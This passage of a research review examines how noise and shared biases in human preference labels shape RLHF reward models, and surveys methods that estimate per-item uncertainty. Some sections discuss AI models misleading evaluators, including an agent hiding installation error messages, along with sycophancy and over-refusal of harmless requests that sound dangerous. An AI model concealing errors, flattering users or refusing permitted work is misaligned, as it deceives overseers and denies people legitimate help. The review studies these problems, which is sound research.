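The penalty made responses shorter, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge with open-ended questions. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. RLHF without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused these changes.

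The reward model and any noise in its training data were the same in every run, yet the policy's confidence and accuracy changed. This may be partly because short answers have less room for caveats or reasoning. Either way, researchers can't infer the reward model's errors from which behaviours increase during training alone.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues also reviewed 30 published attempts to reduce biases in preference learning. None reported the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than shifted it to another behaviour. They argue that researchers should track several behaviours at once in the trained policy's own responses.

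### Correctness and confidence

People often underweight accuracy when they judge an answer's overall quality. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), one group of annotators checked responses for specific types of error, and another rated their overall quality. The overall ratings under-represented factual errors and departures from the source material.

Noise could explain this if only some annotators in the second group noticed the errors. But the annotators may also have noticed them and cared more about other things, or not bothered to check. The paper emphasises that annotators look for shortcuts, which makes them more likely to judge an answer by its fluency than by facts that take effort to verify.

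A second experiment in the same paper gives clearer evidence of a shared bias. The researchers generated responses that varied in how assertive they sounded and asked annotators to look for errors. Assertiveness strongly affected judgements of factuality, so confident answers seemed more accurate than they were. The annotators probably weren't indifferent to accuracy, since they had been told to check the facts. If they had only been guessing, the tone of the answer wouldn't have changed their average judgement.

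Suppose annotators value confident wording at 3 units and correctness at 2. A correct but hesitant answer then scores 1 unit lower than a wrong but confident one, and 73% of annotators choose the wrong one, even if every prompt is equally noisy. Collecting more votes would only make the wrong answer more certain to win.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study a related problem mathematically. Their annotator sees only part of what an AI system did, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses between two attempts with the usual logistic noise. They prove that, under certain conditions, RLHF produces a policy that makes its performance look better than it is, puts unnecessary effort into impressing the annotator, or does both.

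For example, an AI agent might hide the error messages from a program that failed to install. An annotator who sees a clean log would sincerely prefer that attempt. Every annotator could make the same choice and still be wrong, because the problem comes from what annotators can see and doesn't depend on noise varying between prompts.

It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary training. One experimental paper reported that RLHF teaches language models to mislead the people who evaluate them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, criticises the paper's setup. The critics corrected the problems in one of the experiments, ran it again, and found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in products trained on user feedback,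 but they doubt that it happens much with paid annotators.

More recent work on factuality tries to correct the labels directly. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, by Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, uses a variant of DPO in which each response is also labelled as factual or not. If annotators preferred the less factual response, the method swaps the two. It also puts extra emphasis on pairs that clearly differ in correctness.

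The swap deals with wrong preferences, which a noise scale can't do. The extra emphasis could also help where annotators preferred the right answer by too small a margin. An improvement from the whole method therefore wouldn't show which problem was more serious. Researchers could find out by applying each step separately to pairs where experts know the correct answer.

### Flattery

Flattery, which researchers usually call sycophancy, includes praising users and agreeing with their mistakes. Noise in annotators' judgements might explain it. Suppose a user makes a false claim about tax law, and one response politely agrees while another corrects it. Annotators can easily see which response is more pleasant, but they may not know which one is correct.

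Unequal noise alone wouldn't lead most annotators to choose the flattering response to the tax question. As in the earlier example with correctness and tone, it would give that response the higher reward only if the reward model applied weights learned from other kinds of prompt, where tone was easy to judge. If most annotators did choose the flattering response, they probably shared the user's mistake, liked agreement for its own sake, or ignored a fact they couldn't check.

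Flattery may also increase because it is linked to other behaviours. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues measured how length and sycophancy correlate in responses from eight language models. If flattering answers tend to be longer, a reward model that favours length will also favour flattery, even if its annotators don't. In that case a length penalty might reduce flattery, or the language model might learn to flatter in fewer words.

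The LessWrong critics distinguish users from paid annotators. Users rate responses about themselves and their own opinions, so they have more reason to enjoy praise than an annotator reading a stranger's conversation. If feedback from users produced much more flattery than feedback from annotators on the same conversations, that would suggest that people's liking for praise matters more than the difficulty of judging correctness.

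### Refusals

Most people agree that a chatbot should refuse a plainly dangerous request, but Zhang and colleagues found in their study of diverging preferences that borderline requests often divide annotators. According to the theory, reward models should therefore learn large margins in favour of refusing dangerous requests and small margins, in either direction, on borderline ones. If both kinds of request share a weight for refusing, the large margins could also raise the reward for refusing borderline requests and make the chatbot too cautious.

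In *ENCORE*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this. They trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on about 70,000 pairs from two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. On harmful requests, the model correctly gave a refusal a higher reward than an answer 99.3% of the time. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program, it correctly gave the answer the higher reward only 13.6% of the time. A model that always preferred refusals would score 100% and 0%.

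Noise could contribute to such a result. Suppose 95% of annotators want the chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, and 60% want it to answer borderline ones. If the training data contain equal numbers of each and the reward model has only one weight for refusing, it learns the average, 67.5% in favour of refusal, a margin of 0.73. It would then score refusals higher on borderline requests too.

If the 60% was due to noise, with a true margin of 1.6 in favour of answering and a noise scale of 4, then 83% of annotators would want an answer without the extra noise. The average would still favour refusing, by about 0.24. In this example, noise triples the size of the unwanted preference, but the preference exists mainly because the reward model treats two different kinds of request as one.

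The results also depend heavily on the reward model's earlier training. When Li, Chen and colleagues started from Skywork's reward model instead of ordinary Llama weights, their model scored 60% on harmless requests and 100% on harmful ones. With a slightly older Llama model, starting from FsfairX's weights instead of the default ones raised the score on harmless requests from 27% to 78%. Differences this large suggest that much of the caution came from the training data, since safety data alone does little to teach a model when a refusal is unhelpful.

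Neither comparison included the votes of several annotators on each request, so neither can be used to check whether the most disputed requests had the smallest margins. The scores record only which response received the higher reward, so a reward model could get 99.3% on harmful requests with tiny or huge margins.

### Ten safety rules

The main finding of *ENCORE* is not direct evidence that noisy judgements lose weight. Li, Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to help choose ten safety rules from a pool of 100. One rule is that a response shouldn't stereotype people by race, gender or sexual orientation. A language model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, then rated both responses in each of the 70,000 pairs on every rule.

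For each rule, they calculated the entropy of its ratings, which is highest when responses are spread evenly over the possible scores. They also calculated its accuracy, meaning how well its ratings predicted which response was preferred in the original data. Rules with more varied ratings tended to be less accurate. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.93 across the ten rules, −0.84 on HH-RLHF alone and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF alone.

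This entropy describes how one language model rated many different responses, whereas human disagreement is about how several people judge the same response, so one can be high when the other is low. On a five-point scale, a rule that gave each score to a fifth of the responses would have the highest possible entropy, 1.61, but it would still predict every preference if the preferred response always had the higher score. A rule that gave every response a 5 would have an entropy of 0 and predict no preferences.

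Li, Chen and colleagues infer from the correlation that human annotators tend to be decisive and consistent. That doesn't follow either, because people supplied no ratings on these rules. The correlation also rests on only ten points, though it is strong enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. More plausibly, the rules differ in how well they suit these datasets. If most responses obey a rule and the few that break it are obviously bad, the rule's ratings will have low entropy and predict preferences well.

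They also prove that Bradley–Terry training gives a rule almost no weight if its ratings don't favour the preferred responses. This result is closer to the theory of noise, since random error in a rule's ratings would weaken their link with people's choices and so reduce the rule's weight. But the proof assumes the rule is uninformative, and high entropy is at best a rough sign of that.

Their method weights each rule in proportion to e^(−H/2), where H is its entropy. The adjustment is mild, since on a five-point scale the most favoured rule could count for at most 2.2 times as much as the least favoured. It raised average accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench to 88.5%, compared with 85.5% for equal weights. Most of the gain came from one set of questions that models shouldn't answer, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, it rose only from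 70.4% to 72.4%. These results make entropy a useful rule of thumb for combining scores, but they provide no evidence about prompts that people disagree about.

### Strength of the evidence

None of these experiments isolates prompt-dependent noise as the cause of a change in behaviour. To do that, an experiment would need to give the same prompts and responses to annotators who differ only in how reliably they can judge them, then compare the resulting rewards. The last column of the table rates the evidence for noise as the cause, so a low rating doesn't mean the behaviour is rare.

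| Behaviour | Predicted effect of unequal noise | Main evidence | Support for noise as the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Too little weight | Factuality gains value when the model allows for unreliable annotators (*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*) | Limited: the correction would have this effect whatever the cause |
| Length | Too much weight, if annotators value it at all | Large margins follow length (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues), and the preferred length depends on the topic (Bu and colleagues) | Weak: shared or topic-specific tastes also fit |
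| Lists and bold text | Too much weight, if annotators value them at all | A few hundred consistently biased pairs change the reward model (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues) | Weak: the experiment shows that shared bias is enough |
| Confident wording | Too much weight, if annotators value it at all | Assertive answers seem more accurate (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*) | Weak: the average judgement shifts, which points to shared bias |
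| Flattery | Too much weight, if annotators value it at all | Possible link with length (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues) | Very weak: no measurement of noise |
| Refusals | Large margins on dangerous requests, small ones on borderline requests | 99.3% accuracy on harmful requests and 13.6% on harmless ones that sound dangerous (Li, Chen and colleagues) | Weak: earlier training changes the result greatly |

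## Trials of methods that model uncertainty item by item

Votes alone can't distinguish a small difference in quality from a large one that is hard to see, so a method that estimates the noise on each item needs other information. Khorasani and colleagues add preference strength, Fang and colleagues add thresholds of quality, and Liu, Lu and Sun add an assumption about how reliable annotators are. Each addition can separate noise from differences in quality only if its scale is the same across all items. The trials mostly test whether the resulting models are better, and it is much harder to test whether the noise estimates are right.

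### What "much better" might mean

Suppose annotators also say whether the better response is better by more than a certain amount. That amount could be a fixed number of reward units on every prompt, or it could depend on how clearly annotators see the difference and so be measured in noise units. The table shows both cases for the three pairs in the worked example.

| Difference | True margin | Noise scale | Choose the better response | See a lead of over 1 reward unit | See a lead of over 1 noise unit |
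|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious error, fairly easy to spot | 2 | 1 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| Serious error, hard to spot | 2 | 4 | 62% | 56% | 38% |
| Trivial typo | 0.5 | 0.25 | 88% | 12% | 73% |

If annotators think in reward units, their answers differ between the typo and the obvious error, because few people see the typo as a whole unit worse. The noise scale can then be calculated from the two shares. For the hidden error, the log-odds are 0.5 for any lead and 0.25 for a lead over 1, so q(x) is 1 / (0.5 − 0.25) = 4 and the margin is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If annotators think in noise units, the typo and the obvious error get identical answers, and collecting more answers wouldn't help tell the two errors apart.

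Khorasani and colleagues based a version of DPO on each reading. In both, the strength label sets a required lead k, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Let m be the policy's current reward margin in favour of the preferred response. The two versions replace m in the DPO loss with

- m / q(x) − k, which they call advantage-only, or
- ( m − k ) / q(x), which they call whole-residual.

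Suppose a response is "much better". If q(x) is 2, the first expression is positive only when the margin exceeds 6, and the second when it exceeds 3. If q(x) is 0.5, the threshold for the first falls to 1.5, while the second stays at 3. The first expression therefore requires larger margins on noisy prompts, because the required lead is outside the division. In the second, the lead is inside the division, so the required margin stays the same and q(x) changes how sharply the loss penalises a shortfall.

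Dividing by q(x) also makes noisy prompts slower to learn. Without the required lead, both versions use m / q(x), and training would recover the true margin on every prompt if it continued until opposing votes balanced. But each vote's push on the margin is also divided by q(x). When training starts from a margin of zero, standard DPO pushes the typo's margin about 3 times as hard as the hidden error's. Using the correct noise scales in this formula raises that ratio to about 50.

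This matters because the main HelpSteer3 training runs were short. Each final policy had 150 updates of 128 comparisons, enough to cover just over half of the 36,299 training comparisons once. It is unclear whether the larger eventual margins or the weaker early push affected the results more. Khorasani and colleagues describe another method, Adaptive Preference Scaling, which divides the margin by a scale and multiplies the loss by the same scale. This would cancel the weaker push. In one dialogue experiment, a model trained this way won 56.0% of comparisons with the starting model, against 53.4% for DPO.

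### Fitting a scale with five pilot models

Most prompts have only one pair of responses, so there is too little data to estimate each q(x) separately. Khorasani and colleagues instead train a small neural network to predict q(x) from the prompt:

1. They divide the training prompts into five groups.
2. For each group, they train a pilot model on the other four, with q(x) = 1 and the usual required leads.
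3. The pilot then gives a margin m̃ to every pair in the group it hasn't seen.
4. They pool these margins and fit the network by minimising the average of ln( 1 + exp( (k − m̃) / q(x) ) ), plus a small penalty for moving q(x) away from 1.
5. They freeze the network and train the final policy with its predictions.

Holding out each group matters because a pilot would fit its own training pairs too well. The network receives 64 numbers that summarise the prompt. In some versions it also receives the type of task. Its predictions must lie between 0.5 and 2, with a geometric mean of 1 over the training prompts. The noisiest prompt can therefore have at most four times the scale of the clearest one, whereas the typo and the hidden error differ by a factor of 16.

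The loss falls as q(x) rises if the pilot's margin is smaller than the required lead, and as q(x) shrinks if the margin is larger. The fitted scale therefore reflects where the pilots' margins were smaller than the strength labels required. Noisy votes could cause such a shortfall, but so could a difficult task or a prompt unlike the rest of the training data.

The strength labels can move the scale in the wrong direction. Suppose a pilot gives two pairs a margin of 0, and annotators call one preference slight and the other strong. The strong label raises q(x) more because it leaves a shortfall of 3 instead of 1. But in the held-out annotator test, annotators agreed more on strong preferences, which should mean less noise relative to the margin.

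An earlier version learned the policy and the scale together, without fixing the average scale. Most margins fell short of the required lead, so the scale rose almost everywhere, reaching an average of 1.99 with an upper limit of 2. Fixing the geometric mean prevents this rise, but it doesn't make the remaining variation in scale meaningful. In an example from Khorasani and colleagues, two prompts have pilot margins that exceed the required lead by the same amount, yet the loss still falls if one prompt gets a larger scale and the other a smaller one.

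Length can also create differences in scale. DPO's margins come from the log-probabilities of whole responses, which add up over tokens, so a longer response can produce a larger margin without a larger difference per token. Suppose both responses in a pair have the same length, and the pilot's margin equals the required lead at the average length of 8 tokens. On one prompt, two-thirds of the pairs have 6 tokens per response and the rest have 12, while on the other, two-thirds have 7 and the rest have 10. The two prompts have the same average length, labels and margin per token, but the fit gives the first a larger scale, up to twice as large if there is no penalty.

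Khorasani and colleagues therefore also tried dividing each response's log-probability ratio by the number of tokens in the response, both when they fitted the scale and when they trained the policy. In the example, this makes the two scales equal, but it doesn't remove the other possible causes of uneven scales.

### When required leads determine the scale

Khorasani and colleagues also prove when required leads can determine q(x) on a single prompt. Their theorem concerns the whole-residual version and assumes that the score of each comparison, (m − k) / q(x), is known. The scores determine q(x) and all the margins unless each response can be assigned a fixed number so that every required lead is the difference between the numbers of the two responses compared.

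Take three responses, A, B and C. A is slightly better than B, B is slightly better than C, and A is much better than C, so the required leads are 1, 1 and 3. The true margins must add up, because A's lead over C equals its lead over B plus B's lead over C. The required leads don't add up, since 1 + 1 isn't 3. If we add the first two scores and subtract the third, the margins cancel:

score(A, B) + score(B, C) − score(A, C) = −(1 + 1 − 3) / q(x) = 1 / q(x).

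If the scores are 0.5, 0 and 0, then q(x) is 2. Multiplying each score by 2 and adding its required lead gives margins of 2, 1 and 3.

If A is instead only "better" than C, the third required lead is 2. The first two leads then add up to the third, so the same sum is zero whatever q(x) is. Scores of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 fit a scale of 2 with margins of 2, 1 and 3 and a scale of 4 with margins of 3, 1 and 4 equally well.

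A prompt can also meet the condition if the same pair appears twice with different strength labels. A prompt with only one comparison between two different responses never meets it. Only 12 of the 22,756 HelpSteer3 prompts meet the condition, 11 of them because of repeated pairs, and none of the 6,765 HelpSteer2 prompts do.

The scales can't be determined even for those 12 prompts, because nobody observes the scores. An annotator who clicks "much better" reports a direction and a strength, but not the exact value of (m − k) / q(x). Khorasani and colleagues therefore don't use the theorem to justify their fitted scales or claim that the scales recover annotation noise. The theorem is more useful as a guide to collecting data. Developers would need many judgements of the same pair against several fixed leads, from annotators who understood those leads the same way on every prompt.

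### Better policies without proven noise estimates

To test the methods, Khorasani and colleagues trained two Llama models on HelpSteer3 and compared their responses with those of a model trained by standard DPO. They used a Skywork reward model to judge the responses to 800 prompts. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±3.5 percentage points.

| Training method | Wins over DPO, 1B model | Wins over DPO, 8B model |
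|---|---|---|
| Required leads, constant scale | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| Advantage-only, learned scale | 56.9% | 53.3% |
| Whole-residual, learned scale | 55.9% | 55.8% |
| Length-normalised whole-residual, constant scale | – | 56.56% |
| Length-normalised whole-residual, learned scale | 61.5% | 65.31% |

The last two rows give the best test of the learned scale, since both methods use required leads and length normalisation. The learned-scale policy won 57.7% of the time against the constant-scale one (confidence interval 54.3% to 61.0%). On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 21.6%, compared with 17.8% for the constant scale and 16.4% for DPO. Longer answers don't explain the gain, because the learned-scale policy's answers were slightly shorter than DPO's.

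However, the benefit depended on the rest of the method. Without length normalisation, learned scales improved the 1B model's results by 5 to 6 points but made little difference to the 8B model's. The 8B whole-residual policy used a scale borrowed from the 1B pilots, which may have contributed to the weaker effect. The main results also come from one training run per method, so some differences could be due to chance.

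Another experiment suggests that a scale can be useful even if it measures disagreement poorly. Khorasani and colleagues trained networks to predict how widely annotators' judgements varied on each pair. On prompts the networks hadn't seen, the correlation between predicted and actual variation was only 0.015. A 1B policy trained with the resulting scale still won 54.4% of comparisons with DPO on the 800 prompts, and 55.1% in a second training run. The whole-residual method with its usual scale won 55.9%.

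The correlation is low partly because HelpSteer3's filters had removed most strong disagreements. But it leaves unclear why the policy succeeded. The scale might help by identifying difficult prompts, or uneven training weights might help for some unrelated reason. Researchers could test this by shuffling the learned scales between prompts. If the win rate stayed the same, the gain wouldn't depend on which prompts got the large scales. They could also compare win rates on prompts with high and low human agreement, since an average over all prompts doesn't show where the improvement occurred.

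### Two thresholds for every response

Fang and colleagues' reward model gives each response an average reward r and a standard deviation s, which describes how much judgements of that response vary. Unlike a prompt's noise scale, s can differ between two responses to the same prompt. Votes don't determine r and s, so Fang and colleagues add two fixed quality thresholds, t₁ and the higher t₂.

Let a₁ be the share of judgements that put a response above t₁, and a₂ the share that put it above t₂. If judgements follow a normal distribution, then

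a₁ = Φ( (r − t₁) / s ) and a₂ = Φ( (r − t₂) / s ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values for which Φ gives a₁ and a₂. Then

r − t₁ = s · z₁ and r − t₂ = s · z₂.

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes r and leaves

s = ( t₂ − t₁ ) / ( z₁ − z₂ ), and therefore r = t₁ + s · z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If 98% of judgements put a response above the lower threshold and 50% put it above the higher one, z₁ is 2 and z₂ is 0, so the standard deviation is 1 and the average reward is 1. If the shares for a second response are 69% and 50%, z₁ is 0.5 and z₂ is still 0, so the standard deviation is 4 but the average reward is still 1. With a single threshold at 1, both responses would have a share of 50%, and the difference in spread would not be visible.

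The distance between the thresholds provides a common unit, which comparisons lack. Price plays the same role in a choice experiment, and both methods assume that a unit means the same thing everywhere. The thresholds also need to be well placed, because thresholds that are very close together give nearly the same information, and extreme ones leave almost every response on the same side.

Fang and colleagues prove that the estimates of r and s converge to the true values as the numbers of votes and threshold labels increase. In their simulation, where the threshold labels came from the same random judgements as the votes, the method recovered both quantities. Its accuracy declined as the researchers corrupted more of the labels, up to 40%, but it still beat a model that estimated a variance without thresholds.

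### Identified variance or outside knowledge

The preference datasets contained no suitable threshold labels from people, so Fang and colleagues generated them with other models. They used a 3-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The language models scored responses from 1 to 10 on six qualities, such as factual correctness and completeness. The thresholds separated the bottom quarter, the middle half and the top quarter of the scores.

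These labels don't match the theory, whose derivation uses the share of judgements above each threshold and requires those judgements to vary for the same reasons as the votes. Here, an outside model gives each response one score, which puts it in one of three groups, so the labels contain no information about whether people would disagree. If the reward model could predict that score perfectly from the text, the labels would favour a standard deviation close to zero, even for a response that divided people. So s may partly measure how hard the outside model's score is to predict.

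The Skywork thresholds could also mislabel responses, because they apply across prompts and comparisons don't fix the overall level of rewards on each prompt. They could label every response to one prompt as good and every response to another as bad because of an arbitrary difference in level. Scores on DeepSeek's fixed list of qualities are less prone to this error.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench. All the trained reward models started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

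| Source of threshold labels | Accuracy of the source alone | Trained on MultiPref | Trained on HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley–Terry with soft labels) | – | 72.6% | 87.1% |
| None (average and variance from votes) | – | 78.3% | 88.2% |
| Skywork | 93.1% | 82.9% | 88.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86.1% | 80.7% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 81.7% | 83.1% | 87.6% |

The thresholds improved accuracy considerably on MultiPref but hardly at all on HelpSteer2, where the ordinary model was already good. Accuracy rose most for a 1-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, from 44.7% to 67.0% with Skywork's labels.

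Accuracy changed much less on PPE-P, the benchmark of human preferences. The 8B models trained on MultiPref scored 60.4% with the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and between 60.5% and 61.3% with thresholds. A 3B model trained on the same votes scored 58.2% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's thresholds, below the ordinary model's 59.3%. The 1B model scored 56.8% both with Skywork's thresholds and with a variance estimated from votes alone.

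Calibration improved more consistently, but again mainly on RewardBench. For the 8B models trained on MultiPref, the best Brier score with thresholds was 0.151 on RewardBench, compared with 0.203 for the ordinary model. On PPE-P it was 0.228, compared with 0.234. Always predicting 50% gives 0.25, so on PPE-P both models were only slightly better than that at predicting which response people would prefer.

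One would expect this pattern if the labels simply passed on the outside model's knowledge of good answers. Skywork alone scored 93.1% on RewardBench, well above the models that learned from its labels. Some models beat their source, such as the MultiPref model with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's labels, which scored 83.1% against 81.7%. But that model also learned from people's votes, and combining two sources of information can work better than using either alone, even if the variance contributes nothing.

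The baselines learned only from votes, so they lacked this information. A fairer comparison would train a reward model with a fixed standard deviation on the same three-way labels. If that model did equally well, the improvement would be due to the outside labels. The simulation is good evidence that two thresholds can identify variance, but without that comparison, the benchmark results are weak evidence that identifying variance improves reward models.

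### What the variance did for policies

Fang and colleagues included the models with thresholds in their best-of-N and PPO tests. For best-of-N, they selected among up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts and treated the scores of a larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, as the true measure of quality. The models with thresholds chose better responses than the other models, and Skywork's labels worked best. In PPO, policies trained with the threshold models avoided the rapid decline that followed training with majority labels or with a variance but no thresholds.

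These comparisons have the same limitation, because only the better-performing models had outside labels. Another test avoids it by changing how one trained model uses its variance. Instead of choosing the response with the highest average reward, the researchers subtracted a multiple of s:

cautious reward = r − c · s, with c greater than zero.

Choosing by this lower reward produced better responses. The outside labels were the same in both cases, so s itself contained useful information. It may have identified responses whose scores were likely to be wrong, which would reduce the best-of-N failure in which the highest score often reflects a large error. This would help even if s had nothing to do with disagreement between people.

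The training data limit what the trial can show about disagreement. Fang and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each response and left out of training every pair whose votes split evenly. In one of their four datasets, PersonalLLM, the ten "annotators" were reward models.

### Noise that depends on the annotator

Liu, Lu and Sun let consistency depend on the annotator's context, such as age, education or expertise. With c for this context, the probability of preferring y₁ is

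σ( g(c) · ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ) ),

where

g(c) = ψ₀(c) + γ · ψ(c).

Here ψ₀ is the part of the annotator's reliability assumed to be known, ψ is another known function of the context, and γ is a set of weights to estimate. Without ψ₀, doubling γ and halving all the rewards would leave the probability of every vote unchanged.

Suppose ordinary annotators choose the correct answer 62% of the time and experts choose it 88% of the time on the same questions. The learned margins are 0.5 for ordinary annotators and 2 for experts. If we set g to 1 for ordinary annotators, the reward margin is 0.5 and g is 4 for experts. If we set g to 1 for experts, the reward margin is 2 and g is 0.25 for ordinary annotators. This choice changes the unit of reward, but experts are four times as consistent either way.

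The estimated part must not be able to reproduce the known part. If ψ₀ is 1 for everybody but ψ also contains an adjustable constant, the model can still double all of g(c) and halve the rewards to compensate.

Annotator noise is easier to separate from reward than prompt noise is, because different people can judge the same pair. If they all value the same things, the pair's true margin is the same for each of them, so differences in agreement reveal differences in consistency, whereas two different prompts have no shared margin. This advantage disappears if experts receive only expert questions. A group with different tastes would look inconsistent, or even adversarial, since g(c) can be negative.

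Liu, Lu and Sun alternate between fitting the rewards and fitting the noise, holding the other fixed each time. Each step is a well-behaved problem, although the joint problem isn't. Their proof of convergence requires a starting point close to the true values. They also calculate a confidence interval for each reward. In simulations with 200, 400 and 600 comparisons, their 95% intervals for the model's parameters contained the true values 95.8%, 94.8% and 95.2% of the time.

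Liu, Lu and Sun use the intervals in a cautious form of best-of-N, which picks the response with the highest lower limit. Suppose one response has an estimated reward of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.8, and another has 1.5 with a standard error of 0.2. Their lower limits are about 0.4 and 1.1, so the rule picks the second. Liu, Lu and Sun prove that the rule's expected loss, compared with always choosing the best response, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. They report that the rule can improve on ordinary best-of-N with real language models.

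The method could correct the hidden error's margin if some annotators were experts and the model had information identifying them. It can't help when a request is so unclear that it confuses all annotators equally, because g(c) doesn't depend on the prompt.

### Detecting disagreement without correcting for it

Zhang and colleagues aim only to find pairs of responses that people disagree about, which doesn't require knowing how large the margin would be without noise. They train reward models on all the annotators' labels to learn a distribution of opinions about each response, then use these distributions to identify the pairs.

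Standard reward models did no better than chance at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, and the distributional models improved on their AUROC by 0.16. A developer could use a distributional model to choose prompts for extra annotation, but it would miss many disputed pairs and flag many agreed ones.

HelpSteer2's separate scores for each response made it easier to model each item's uncertainty than votes alone would have. Scores of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as scores of 1, 3 and 5, but the first set has no spread. Some of the spread in the second set may only reflect how strict each annotator is.

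Ordinal models use the same kind of ordered categories but don't assume the gaps between them are equal. An ordinal model of preference strength estimates the boundaries between categories such as "slightly better" and "much better", and predicts the probability of each category. If the boundaries are the same on every prompt, margins and noise share a common unit. If the boundaries can vary freely by prompt, doubling the boundaries, the margin and the noise leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Khorasani and colleagues make this point about exact ordinal models, which they distinguish from their own method. Fang and colleagues name *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* as the closest earlier work to theirs because it also uses coarse quality labels, though it predicts categories instead of an average and a variance.

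Soft labels record vote shares more accurately than majority labels but don't add a common unit. Some methods create soft labels from preference strength instead of vote shares. Khorasani and colleagues tested one of these, MMPO, with settings that turn "slightly better" into a target probability of 90% and "much better" into 99.9%. The 8B policy trained with MMPO won 45.8% of comparisons with DPO on the 800 prompts. These settings equate a strong preference with near-certain agreement, which would be wrong for any pair with strong opinions on both sides.

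### Discounting and flipping labels

Other methods treat an unexpected label as probably a mistake and give it less weight, remove it or reverse it. This makes sense if an annotator clicked the wrong button, but it can suppress minority views.

If 70% of annotators prefer response A and 30% prefer B, a standard reward model learns a margin of 0.85. A method that gives the minority's votes half the usual weight raises the margin to 1.54, as if 82% preferred A. A method that flips those votes makes the preference look unanimous. The effect is the same whether the 30% were careless or had a different opinion.

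Most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues studied came from individual preferences, so most minority votes in such data aren't simple mistakes. Discounting them repeats the problem that *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* describes for majority labels, but the problem is harder to notice here because the dissenting votes are still in the dataset.

The minority may also be right. If a fifth of annotators are specialists who all choose the correct answer, and three-quarters of the rest choose a confident but wrong one, the wrong answer gets 60% of the votes. A method that follows the majority would then discount or flip the specialists' labels and make the error worse. The factuality method of Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues is safer here because it flips a preference only when separate labels show that the preferred response is less factual.

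Selecting data by the model's current predictions can also make training unstable. Khorasani and colleagues reproduced β-DPO, which adjusts β during training. It trains on 80% of the pairs in each batch, favouring those whose margins are close to the recent average. On HelpSteer3, its 8B policy won only 8.7% of comparisons with DPO and wrote responses more than twice as long. On HelpSteer2, its 1B policy won 57.6%. The researchers hadn't tuned the method exhaustively, and it changes β as well as the data, so the 8B result doesn't show that selecting pairs is always harmful.

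### Disagreement and lack of data

A reward model can be uncertain because people disagree or because it has too little data. In the earlier example, 10,000 annotators split 62–38, so the data determine the margin precisely even though people disagree. With an unusual request, everyone might agree on the better response, but the reward model may have seen nothing similar.

The methods estimate different mixtures of these two kinds of uncertainty.

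| Estimate | What it mainly reflects | Effect of more votes |
|---|---|---|
| Khorasani and colleagues' q(x) | Where the pilots' margins fall short of the strength labels | Shortfalls from lack of data shrink, but those from disagreement remain |
| Fang and colleagues' s, with threshold judgements from people | How much judgements of a response vary | The estimate becomes more precise but doesn't approach zero |
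| Fang and colleagues' s, with labels from an outside model | Partly how hard the outside score is to predict | Little direct effect |
| Liu, Lu and Sun's confidence interval | Lack of data | It shrinks towards zero |
| Zhang and colleagues' distribution | Differences between annotators | The estimate becomes more precise but doesn't approach zero |

If a response's score is uncertain because there is too little data, developers can collect more votes, and until then they can reasonably avoid responses whose high scores may be errors. If the score is uncertain because people disagree, more votes will only confirm the disagreement, and subtracting a multiple of s penalises the response for being controversial.

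In the earlier Pell Grant example, telling students about the grant has an average benefit of 1.2, with a standard deviation of 4.4. If this penalty subtracts two-thirds of the standard deviation, the reward falls to about −1.7. A policy trained on the average would mention the grant, but one trained on the penalized reward would leave it out, even if everyone's preferences were known exactly.
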